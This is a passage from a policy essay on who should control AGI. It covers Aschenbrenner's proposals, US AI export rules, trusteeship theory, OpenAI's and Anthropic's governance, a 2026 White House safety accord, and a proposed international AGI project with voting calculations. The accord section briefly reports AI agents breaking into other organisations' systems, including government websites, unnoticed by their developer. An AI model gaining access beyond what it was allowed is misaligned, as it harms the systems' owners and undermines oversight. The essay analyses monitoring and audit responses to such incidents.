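In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied similar ideas to AGI in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. One of them, *IV. The Project*, predicted that the US government would have an AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028, after the leading laboratories merged more or less voluntarily. Close democratic allies would join under a pact like the Quebec Agreement. Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to offer a wider group of countries, including non-democracies, a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) and a promise not to attack them with it. In return they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on uses of AI that could have military value.

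His model was the nuclear bargain of the Cold War, in which most countries gave up the bomb and received help with nuclear energy. A country can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice and start building a weapon, as North Korea did, so the nuclear powers have a continuing reason to keep their side of the bargain. But a country that gave up its AI project and left the arrangement after the United States had gained a decisive advantage would have nothing left to bargain with.

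Aschenbrenner trusted American institutions because the country's courts, constitution and norms had restrained the government for centuries. He saw the matter as urgent because of China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he warned that a lead of only months might be decisive and that a dictator with superintelligence could use robotic police to make his rule permanent. He dismissed a safety treaty with Beijing as "fanciful" and wanted the United States to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". He also expected American laboratories to leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

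At the end of 2026, the laboratories have not merged, and officials steer the release of models but do not run their own project. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and he was right that the US government would treat the strongest models as a matter of national security. But the geopolitical course he described was only one possibility. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to him, called the story of inevitable American hegemony extremely dangerous and argued for sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and even some power over it, with rival nations.

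Aschenbrenner's defence of democracy is also hard to reconcile with his plan. He wrote that he believed in freedom because he did not know what the right values were, and wanted a system that could correct its errors. People outside the United States would notice many errors that Americans miss, yet he would have most of their governments accept terms set by Washington and a few allies.

### What the United States has offered other countries

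American offers since 2025 have been more commercial than Aschenbrenner's. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of American AI, and the department launched a programme in October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. Groups of companies apply with a package that includes everything from chips to finished applications. They had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the department chose the first 33 groups, whose packages American diplomats will offer abroad from a "menu", as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the administration now uses as its official term for AI.)

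The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the terms:

- An American company must lead each group.
- American content should normally make up at least 51% of the value of the hardware.
- Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company that owns the AI model, though there is some flexibility for models whose weights anyone can download.
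- Companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, cannot join.
- A foreign firm can be the main hardware supplier or provide the model only in exceptional cases, and only for its home country.

The Commerce Secretary chooses export packages that advance the American national interest, and the International Trade Administration hopes they will lead to global infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values". Sellers of the chosen packages may get diplomatic support, faster export reviews and referrals for federal finance, but they are not guaranteed an export licence. None of these benefits protects a buyer if the US government later suspends the buyer's service.

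A Kenyan ministry might still get a good deal, particularly if federal finance made the equipment cheaper, but it would be buying the equipment, not receiving a gift. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the programme to approve sales that companies would pursue anyway. If that happens, it would be hard to credit the government with much benevolence.

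Wealth and strategic value seem to count for more than need in American decisions about AI exports. In August the State Department launched a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Two thirds will go to data centres that American companies operate, and American officials will monitor security throughout. Qatar is a rich monarchy of about three million people, and the deal follows a 2025 economic partnership that includes Qatari investment in the United States.

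Other countries faced new restrictions in the same month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company in São Paulo can get chips more easily than a Brazilian one. The rule took effect on the day it was published, and the bureau asked for comments for the next 60 days.

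These offers are weak evidence that the United States would use AGI for everyone's benefit, because it chooses the customers and sets the conditions to serve its own national interest, as great powers ordinarily do. Its security reasons for doing so may still be good.

### What a tenth of the profits would come to

A more benevolent government could share the profits directly. Suppose the United States gave 10% of all American AI profits each year to people in other countries. About 7.9 billion people live outside the United States. Roughly 800 million live in extreme poverty by the World Bank's count, nearly all of them abroad. The table uses two invented levels of profit and ignores the cost of making the payments.

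| Yearly AI profits (invented) | A 10% share | Each person abroad, if all get the same | Each person, if only the poorest 800 million are paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $13 | $125 |
| $12 trillion, about a tenth of today's world output | $1.2 trillion | $152 | $1,500 |

The World Bank sets the extreme poverty line at $3 a day in American prices, or about $1,100 a year. In the most generous case, the payments alone would lift everyone now below that line above it. In the least generous, each person would get $13 a year, which few people would accept as compensation for having no say over AGI. Both cases would fulfil the same 10% promise, and in both the United States would decide who gets the money.

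If Americans divided the other 90% equally, each of them would get about 210 times as much as each person abroad. For everyone in the world to get the same, the foreign share would have to be 96%.

Defenders can reply that profits are a small part of what a new technology is worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, while most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. People abroad could therefore gain far more from cheap AI doctors than from any dividend. This is a good reply, but prices fell in the past partly because competitors copied each new product. Under Aschenbrenner's bargain, other countries would give up their rival projects, which would remove much of the pressure on an American supplier to lower its prices.

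### Better than a Chinese AGI, or better than shared control?

Defenders of American control usually compare it with control by the Chinese Communist Party, and on that comparison their case is strong. Aschenbrenner points to China's mass surveillance, its detention of Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong. In its 2025 report, Freedom House, an American research group, scored the United States 84 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, and China 9. American freedoms sometimes protect foreigners as well. In 2004 American journalists published photographs of American soldiers abusing Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and military courts convicted several of the soldiers. Chinese newspapers would be very unlikely to publish similar evidence against the Chinese army.

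However, a country can treat its own citizens well and foreigners badly. In 1954 the CIA helped to overthrow Jacobo Árbenz, the elected president of Guatemala, and American democracy did not prevent it. American products are also not always safer for foreign users than Chinese ones. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, anyone could download it, and a clinic that runs its own copy doesn't need Beijing's permission to keep using it. China might handle an AGI very differently, so this example does little to weaken Aschenbrenner's warning about a Chinese victory.

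The comparison with China leaves out the possibility that the United States could share control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a version in which the United States holds 52% of the votes but needs wider support for major decisions. Amodei favours a coalition of democracies. If shared control is feasible and safer for people abroad, showing that American AGI is better than Chinese AGI does not justify sole American control.

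The best reply is that sharing control would slow the project down and make a Chinese victory more likely. Whether sharing would still be better depends on how much it raises China's chance of winning. A Kenyan might rate a world with American AGI at 70 out of 100, one with shared AGI at 80 and one with Chinese AGI at 20. If China has a 10% chance of winning when the United States doesn't share control, American control is worth 65 to her on average (90% of 70 plus 10% of 20). Sharing control is better for her if China's chance of winning stays below 25%. If she rates shared AGI at only 72, that chance must stay below about 13%.

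These numbers are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. Someone who greatly fears a Chinese AGI can still favour shared control if she thinks sharing would delay the project only slightly, or that unchecked American power would be much worse than shared power. Aschenbrenner himself expected close allies to contribute talent and parts of the chip supply chain, which might make a joint project faster.

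The argument from China also applies only for a time, because in scenario C the United States has already won and no longer needs to hold all the power to stop China. Raz's test makes the comparison with China even less relevant. The test is whether people do better by following an authority than by using their own judgement, so it is not enough that they do better than they would under a worse authority.

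### Who judges the results

If a government claims legitimacy from its results, someone has to assess them, and American officials who did so would be judging their own work. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, the philosopher Adriana Placani uses a related condition in Raz's theory to criticise it: people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. This condition is hard to meet for AI. The framework under which American officials handle new models is secret, so Kenyans cannot tell whether its results are good for them.

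Defenders can answer that people without a vote in Congress can easily check some results, such as whether fewer children are dying. Researchers in Nairobi counted diagnostic errors with and without an American model, and a Kenyan health ministry could do the same for deaths or costs.

Judging by results works for a clinic, where both sides agree on what counts as success. It works less well for an AGI that helps to teach children or advises judges, because people disagree about what a good education or a just sentence is. A system built on "American values" might do very well by American standards and badly by those of a devout Kenyan or Indonesian family. People abroad might also never find out about some of the most important results, such as whether AGI had made a catastrophe more or less likely.

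### Whether promises survive an election

American voters can replace a benevolent government with a different one every four years. In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, his administration published a rule that required licences for advanced chips worldwide and gave close allies better terms than most other countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally did so in November 2026, noting that nobody had enforced it. Many countries welcomed the repeal, but a government that had planned its data centres around Biden's terms had to start again.

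American HIV treatment abroad is a better test, because it may be the most benevolent thing the United States has done this century. President George W. Bush launched the programme, PEPFAR, in 2003, and it continued under the next three presidents. The State Department credits it with saving about 25 million lives, many of them in Kenya and its neighbours. Then on 20 January 2025 Trump paused foreign aid, and clinics across Africa closed or cut services before officials issued waivers for life-saving treatment. Defenders of American benevolence can fairly cite the 22 years of treatment, but the patients whose clinics closed had no say in the decision to fund their treatment or the decision to pause it.

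Ikenberry answers that a leading state should bind itself through institutions that outlast its presidents. NATO has survived every change of president since 1949. The World Trade Organization is less encouraging. The United States helped to create its court of appeal in 1995, became unhappy with the rulings, and blocked the appointment of judges until, in December 2019, the court could no longer hear cases. The Biden administration continued the block, so a change of party did not restore the American commitment to the court.

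A promise about AGI would be safer if other countries already held what it promised them. Under the Forethought proposal, countries in good standing that did not join the project would still receive a share of its ownership. A future president would find it harder to confiscate shares than to cancel an annual payment. Confiscation would still be possible, however. The United States froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves after the Taliban took power in 2021. In scenario C, no other state could make the United States honour the shares.

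### The kind master

Pettit would object to relying on American benevolence even if it never failed, because people who depend on a kind master's goodwill still have a master. Defenders have at least three replies, which support different conclusions.

One argument for this defence is that freedom from domination is only one good among many. Parents of a sick child may reasonably prefer a cure that depends on American goodwill to independence without a cure. This is true, and a strong reason to accept the cure. But supplying it gives the supplier no right to rule the family, just as a doctor who saves a patient's life gains no authority over how the patient lives afterwards.

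Another argument is that small countries have always lived at the mercy of large ones, and that a benevolent power is the best they can hope for. Kagan relies largely on this argument. It was more persuasive in 1998, when countries under American predominance could still arm themselves, form alliances or wait for the balance of power to shift, as many did. A decisive advantage in AGI could remove all of those options, leaving a country that misjudged American intentions with no way to recover.

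Ikenberry gives the most promising reply, that a leader bound by enforceable rules is no longer a master. Pettit could accept this if the people under American power had some control over the rules and the United States could not set them aside at will. But a defender who gives this reply concedes a good deal, because she no longer relies on good results alone. She now thinks that foreigners need some power of their own to keep the results good.

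## Holding AGI in trust for humanity

A trust gives one person control of something and another person the benefit of it. An aunt might leave money to her nephew and appoint a lawyer to manage it until he is 18. The lawyer can choose investments without asking the boy, but she must choose them for his good, and he can sue her if she spends the money on herself. People who want a company or a government to hold AGI in trust for humanity would likewise let it decide alone, but only for humanity's good, and would make it answer for any breach.

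Holding AGI in trust would give foreigners less than a vote but more than benevolence does. Justifying American control by its good results (output legitimacy) leaves the United States free to stop being generous. A trustee has a duty to treat her beneficiaries well, and someone can dismiss or sue her if she fails. Pettit's kind master, by contrast, answers to nobody. The protection a trust gives foreigners therefore depends on whether anyone can dismiss or sue the United States as trustee, and whether people abroad can get them to act.

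### From Locke to the League of Nations

John Locke described government as a trust in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He wrote that a legislature has "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends" and that the people can remove it if it betrays them. He thought the people should also judge whether it had betrayed them, just as anyone who appoints a deputy judges the deputy's work. Because the people both create the trust and benefit from it, Locke's theory offers little support to a ruler they never appointed.

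Edmund Burke applied the idea to rule over foreigners. By 1783 the East India Company, a London trading firm, governed millions of people in Bengal. Burke told the House of Commons that the Company held this power in trust and that it was "of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable". But he meant accountable to Parliament, which he believed had given the Company its trust. Parliament later impeached Warren Hastings, the Company's former governor-general, and the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial. No Bengali had standing to bring the case. American AI companies today are in a similar position in one respect, since the politicians who could hold them to account answer to American voters.

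After the First World War, the victors took over Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. Under Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant (1919), they were to govern these territories as "mandates". The article described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and called their well-being "a sacred trust of civilisation". Britain received Tanganyika, and France received Syria, although an American commission had toured Syria in 1919 and found strong opposition to French rule.

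### What the League's supervisors could enforce

The Permanent Mandates Commission in Geneva supervised the governing powers. Most of its members came from countries that held no mandates. They read each power's annual report and questioned its officials, sometimes sharply. Inhabitants could petition the Commission, but only through the government they were complaining about, which added its own comments. The Commission did not visit the territories or hear petitioners in person. It could only advise the League's Council, where several of the governing powers sat and decisions normally had to be unanimous.

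In 1922 South African forces bombed the Bondelswarts, a herding people in South West Africa who had resisted a tax on dogs, and killed about a hundred of them. The Commission criticised South Africa, but South Africa kept the mandate. In 1928 the Samoan businessman Olaf Nelson travelled to Geneva to support a petition with about 8,000 signatures against New Zealand's administration, but the Commission refused to hear him.

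The Commission did have some influence. The historian Susan Pedersen argues in *The Guardians* (2015) that the system mattered mainly because of publicity. Governments had to publicly defend their rule in terms of the inhabitants' welfare, which colonial powers did not have to do elsewhere. The Commission also resisted South Africa's attempts to treat South West Africa as its own territory.

After the League of Nations dissolved in 1946, South Africa refused to put South West Africa, now Namibia, under the United Nations' new trusteeship system. Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa at the International Court of Justice, arguing that apartheid violated the trust. In 1966, after nearly six years, the court dismissed the case on its president's casting vote, ruling that the two countries had no legal interest of their own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. The inhabitants could not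 sue either, since only states can bring cases there. In 1971 the court advised that South Africa had to leave, but the territory became independent only in 1990, after a long war.

A supervisor can remove a trustee only if someone has the power to force the trustee out. South Africa eventually left Namibia under pressure from guerrillas, foreign troops and sanctions. In scenario C, the United States could overrule every other state, so it would face no comparable pressure as trustee. Any trust would have to bind the United States before the country gained that power.

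### Benvenisti on what states owe foreigners

The Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti revived the idea without the claim that some peoples cannot govern themselves. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he says that states used to resemble owners of secluded mansions but now resemble families with small flats in one crowded building, where what each does at home constantly affects the others. He argues that each government is a trustee for humanity as well as for its own citizens, because all people have equal moral worth and an interest in governing their own lives, and because each state has exclusive control of a part of the earth's resources.

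The resulting duties are modest. A government should weigh the interests of the foreigners whom its policies affect, and give them a chance to be heard. It may usually put its own citizens first, but it should accommodate foreigners when its citizens would lose nothing by it.

On this view, the Commerce Department could still have cut off Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026 if it had good security reasons. But it should have considered the foreign banks and hospitals that would lose the service and heard from them first, or afterwards if there was no time. It should also have given some of them a few days' notice if it could do so at no risk to Americans. This is close to the due consideration that Miller thinks outsiders can demand, with the important addition of a hearing.

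The weak point is who decides whether a state has met its duty. If each state decides for itself, the trustee judges its own conduct. If other states decide, powerful ones may use humanity's interests as a pretext for interfering with weak ones, and the history of the mandates gives reason to fear this. Benvenisti responds by keeping the duties light and leaving states wide discretion. This protects Kenya from interference, but it also leaves the United States free to hear Kenyans and then disregard them.

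### Three candidates and the parts of a trust

In an ordinary trust, a founder hands over property, an instrument sets out the terms, a trustee manages the property for the beneficiaries, and a court enforces the terms. In 1804 the English judge William Grant explained why a trust for a vague good purpose fails: "There must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." Charities are the main exception. They benefit the public, so a public official, usually an attorney general, enforces their duties.

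| Part of a trust | OpenAI | Anthropic | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | The people who set up a charity in 2015 | The company itself | The American people |
| Instrument | The charity's legal documents, and a charter of 2018 | A trust agreement and the company's certificate of incorporation | The US Constitution |
| Trustee | The charity's directors | The members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elected and appointed officials |
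| Beneficiaries | All of humanity | Humanity in the long term | Americans and their descendants |
| Enforcement | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The company and some of its stockholders | American courts and voters |

OpenAI used the language of trusteeship most plainly when it declared in its charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". "Fiduciary" is the legal term for the kind of duty a trustee owes. But the charter is a statement of principles, and officials can enforce only the duties of the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation kept about a quarter of the shares in the company that makes the models and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

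The charity's directors had already tried to use their power over management. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to remove him, but the employees and an investor had more power in practice. Humanity, the beneficiary, had no part in the dispute. A Kenyan who thinks the Foundation has neglected its mission can write to the attorney general of California, who answers to Californian voters and does not have to act.

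Anthropic has a more elaborate arrangement, which it described again in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public. As a "public benefit corporation" under Delaware law, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted something more because the corporate form permits directors to consider the public but makes them directly accountable only to stockholders.

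The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust and the founders together choose every director. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. The company says they have no financial stake in it and choose new trustees themselves, "in consultation with Anthropic". Nobody outside this group, in America or abroad, can vote a trustee out.

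Even the trust's majority on the board has been less secure than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats but had not replaced one of its directors, who had resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. At that point Anthropic had also not published the trust agreement, which defines the trustees' duties.

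Enforcement is the least satisfactory part. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes people involved in the trust's design, who wrote that the company can enforce the agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) adds that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and calls this "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. But the trust is meant to limit the influence of profit, and the company and its investors hold the power to enforce it.

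Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit. Directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit, but only stockholders can sue over how they do so. In a listed company, those stockholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A patient in Nairobi whose clinic relied on Anthropic's models therefore could not bring such a case, though an investor there with $2 million of the company's stock could.

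The US government fits Locke's pattern well as a trustee for Americans, who can vote officials out and take them to court. As a trustee for humanity, it lacks almost every element of that pattern. The Constitution's framers wrote that they wanted to secure liberty "to ourselves and our posterity", and in 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, which would make it harder for a foreign bank to challenge an order like the one in June. The bank's own government could protest to the State Department, but it could do that even if the United States were not a trustee.

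### The accord of 29 September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

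According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to monitor what their models can do, whether they behave as intended, and the risk that they help someone make biological or chemical weapons. They also agreed to ensure that models do not break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems, and a committee of independent directors should receive all the reports.

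The signatories created no new legal requirement, though they said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they also announced no means of enforcement. A company that breaks the accord breaks a promise to the president and its competitors. According to Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" but did not name any. Görgen mainly objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports and that the rest of the world was absent when the Americans made these decisions.

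*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Outside checks could still do a lot of good. OpenAI did not notice when its agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found out. An auditor that the company hires and pays has less freedom than Transluce had. Financial auditing has the same problem. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading figures for years before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board that inspects auditors and can punish them,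 but there is no equivalent board for AI auditors.

A White House task force supervises the accord. In October its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and one of them began planning a system to give the government early warning of breaches, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). These steps might have shortened the twelve weeks Australia waited to hear about the Medicare breach. But the warnings would go to Washington, and Australians would depend on American officials to pass them on.

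Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the companies wanted to give "the American people and our customers" confidence in the technology, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Meta has billions of customers abroad, so this includes many foreigners, but as buyers of a product. Safer models would protect everyone else too. However, the four layers cover only accidents and misuse. A trustee for humanity would also have to consider who gets access, who shares the gains and how much power the companies may accumulate. Because the layers leave these questions out, the signatories could comply fully and still serve mainly themselves.

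### Humanity's interest against shareholders' and voters'

Trust law is strict about divided loyalties. The aunt's lawyer normally may not buy the nephew's house from the trust, even at a fair price, unless the terms of the trust, a court or a fully informed adult beneficiary allows it. The rule exists because someone who stands to gain is a poor judge of fairness, and the beneficiary often cannot find out what happened.

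AI companies have a conflict of this kind every time they release a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would earn a company $5 billion and be worth another $3 billion to its customers, but carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 billion, so the world would be $2 billion worse off on average. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, because the law doesn't make them pay its debts. Their expected loss is $1 billion, against a gain of $5 billion. A director who served only shareholders would therefore release the model, while a trustee for humanity would hold it back.

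The law requires Anthropic's directors to balance these interests but does not specify how much weight to give each. OpenAI accepted a firmer rule in its 2025 agreements with the two attorneys general. On safety and security questions, its directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. This is closer to a real trustee's duty, but it does not cover price or access, which also matter a lot to people abroad, and the directors still decide which questions count as safety questions.

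For the government, the difficulty is that it answers to American voters. If American computing power were scarce and a president gave hospitals in Nairobi priority over hospitals in Ohio, Ohioans could reasonably say that he had broken his trust with them. They could also vote him out, while Kenyans could not vote to keep him. Benvenisti avoids most such conflicts by allowing governments to prefer their own citizens. As a result, his version of trusteeship gives foreigners the least help when their interests conflict with Americans', which is when they most need it.

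When a trustee's loyalties conflict, a court can appoint an independent trustee. No court can do this for AGI, but the same reasoning supports moving some decisions to a body whose members do not all answer to American shareholders or voters.

### What a self-imposed duty is worth

A sceptic could say that a duty is only a promise if the company that holds it wrote it, can rewrite it and is the only one to interpret it. Defenders answer that a public promise gives critics a standard to judge the company by. Critics can accuse any company of harming the world, but if the company has declared a duty to humanity, they can also accuse it of betraying its own purpose. Employees, journalists and officials may take that accusation more seriously.

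OpenAI's recent history supports this. In December 2024 the company proposed a reorganisation that would have ended the charity's control. Former employees and other critics objected that this would betray the mission and appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. Without a declared mission, the critics would have had little to appeal to, but they also needed two officials with the power to block the plan. The Samoans could also appeal to a declared standard, the "sacred trust", but nobody with power in Geneva took their side.

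The language of trusteeship can also help the trustee keep power. The League's members used it to argue that Syrians and Samoans could not yet govern themselves, and the governing powers had a large say in deciding when those peoples were ready. France ended its rule in Syria only in 1946. The holder of an AGI might similarly argue that the world was not ready for shared control, and others would struggle to rebut this because the holder would know more than they did. Such a trustee would be relying on something close to "virtual representation", the old claim that a parliament can speak for people who did not elect it.

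Under the English rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), beneficiaries who are all competent adults, and who are together entitled to all of the trust property, can end the trust and take the property. American courts allow this less readily. Most of the people for whom a company or government would hold AGI are competent adults, so they can fairly ask why they need a trustee they did not choose. The best answer is that some beneficiaries are children and many are not yet born. The unborn cannot vote, and somebody has to look after their interests. That is a good reason to have trustees for AGI, but it does not explain why only Americans should appoint them.

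## A coalition of democracies that shares control

If Americans alone should not appoint the people in charge of AGI, the simplest change is to let allied governments appoint some of them. The United States already shares military secrets with several democracies, and a few of those countries make equipment that an American AGI project would need. A coalition could share chips, safety standards, profits or military protection, but it would share control only if allies could sometimes change what the project did over the US government's objections.

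### Intelsat for AGI

In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat, which owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat as a precedent because people will probably use AGI, like communications satellites, mainly for commercial rather than military or scientific purposes. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, turned the idea into a detailed design with a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

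The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already exchange intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it more likely that China will join later. Other countries and companies worth more than $1 trillion could join by buying shares and accepting the rules.

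Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a threshold the project could change. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The resulting lead over competitors is meant to let the developers slow down when the work becomes dangerous.

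Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Countries "in good standing" would get 10%, half divided equally among them and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale, but companies and individuals who bought shares could not vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the plan gives other countries influence over only a few decisions to make it more feasible and less bureaucratic. MacAskill proposes that major decisions require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Those decisions include the principles the AI must follow, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy). The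 draft treaty adds the choice of company, enforcement of the treaty, and amendments to it. It also suggests a rule against making the AI loyal to any single country or person.

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they verifiably trained no large models without permission and did not attack members. In return, they would get part of the profits, cheap access to some models and the right to trade in AI products. Members would promise to give them a fair share of newly valuable resources and not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade. If every non-member accepted, Kenya would own about 0.07% of the project but have no seat on the board of governors, which is reserved for countries that have contributed more than 1% of the investment.

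MacAskill argues for including allies mainly because they make a dictatorship less likely. An elected leader who wanted to use AGI to stay in power would need several governments to go along with it, and each would fear losing its own independence. He worries that a joint project might be slow and badly run, and that any monopoly on AGI concentrates power. He is only tentatively in favour, and Forethought does not currently plan to take the work further.

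### What an ally's vote is worth

On ordinary decisions, which need a simple majority, the United States decides the outcome alone because it has 52% of the vote. The eight allies have 48% between them, so they can't pass a proposal it opposes or block one it supports, even if they all vote together.

A major decision needs the votes of at least six of the nine founders, so a proposal the United States supports also needs at least five of its eight allies. Of the 256 ways the allies can vote, 93 pass the proposal and 163 block it. Canada's vote decides the outcome only if exactly four of the other seven allies vote yes, which happens in 35 of the 128 ways they can vote, or 27%.

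The draft treaty gives allies much less power, because it requires two thirds of the votes but not the founders' agreement. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale, only 77 points out of 100 would carry votes, and the American 52 would be 67.5% of those, enough to win alone. The United States would need help only if other governments bought more than one of the 23 points. Even if governments bought all of them, the United States could win with the new shareholders' support and without any founding ally.

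| Rule for a proposal that the United States supports | Ways the eight allies could vote that would block it, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0 |
| Two thirds of votes; companies own the 23% | 0 |
| Two thirds of votes; governments own the 23% and side with the United States | 0 |
| Two thirds of votes; governments own the 23%, and they and the countries in good standing all oppose | 255 |
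| Two thirds of founders as well; the United States already has enough votes | 163 |

In the fourth row, the United States needs all eight allies, because 52% plus 15% is 67%, only just over two thirds. Each ally would then have a veto. But this would happen only if every other government in the project opposed Washington, which seems unlikely.

The counts treat all combinations as equally probable, but real governments don't vote like that. Japan, South Korea and Germany host American troops and might hesitate to oppose the United States on something it badly wanted. But four allies that promised to vote together could block any major decision that needed the founders' agreement. Partly for this kind of reason, MacAskill wants the allies to form a group before they negotiate with Washington.

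### A seat, a veto and influence

Canada would have a seat for ordinary decisions. Its governor could read the documents, raise objections and warn Ottawa about upcoming decisions. This would help, since in June 2026 many governments learned from the news that they had lost access to Anthropic's models. But Canada could influence these decisions only by persuading the Americans.

Canada would also share a veto over major decisions. A veto is most useful when doing nothing is safe. Four allies could block the release of a model they thought was dangerous, or a change to its principles that they disliked. They could not make the project deploy a medical model that Washington wanted to hold back, because nothing passes without American votes.

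A veto also does not help when somebody needs to act. If the United States broke the treaty by secretly training its own model, enforcement would count as a major decision, and the American votes could block it. MacAskill's lists of major decisions do not include starting a training run, although the project would have to follow a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes. This omission is odd, because training is the decision that puts everyone at risk, and so the one in which people outside the United States have the best claim to a say.

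Belfield describes a technical remedy for this gap, which is to design chips that start a large training run only after every participating government has approved it cryptographically. Each ally could then veto a large training run, however many shares it held. The hardware would take time to develop, and the United States might not accept a design that let one small ally stop the project.

These arrangements would meet part of allied citizens' claim. The eight allied countries have about 420 million people and the United States about 340 million, but the allies would have 15% of the votes and the United States 52%. An American would therefore have about four times as much voting weight as the average allied citizen. Wealth does not explain the gap either, since the allies' combined economy is about two thirds the size of the American one.

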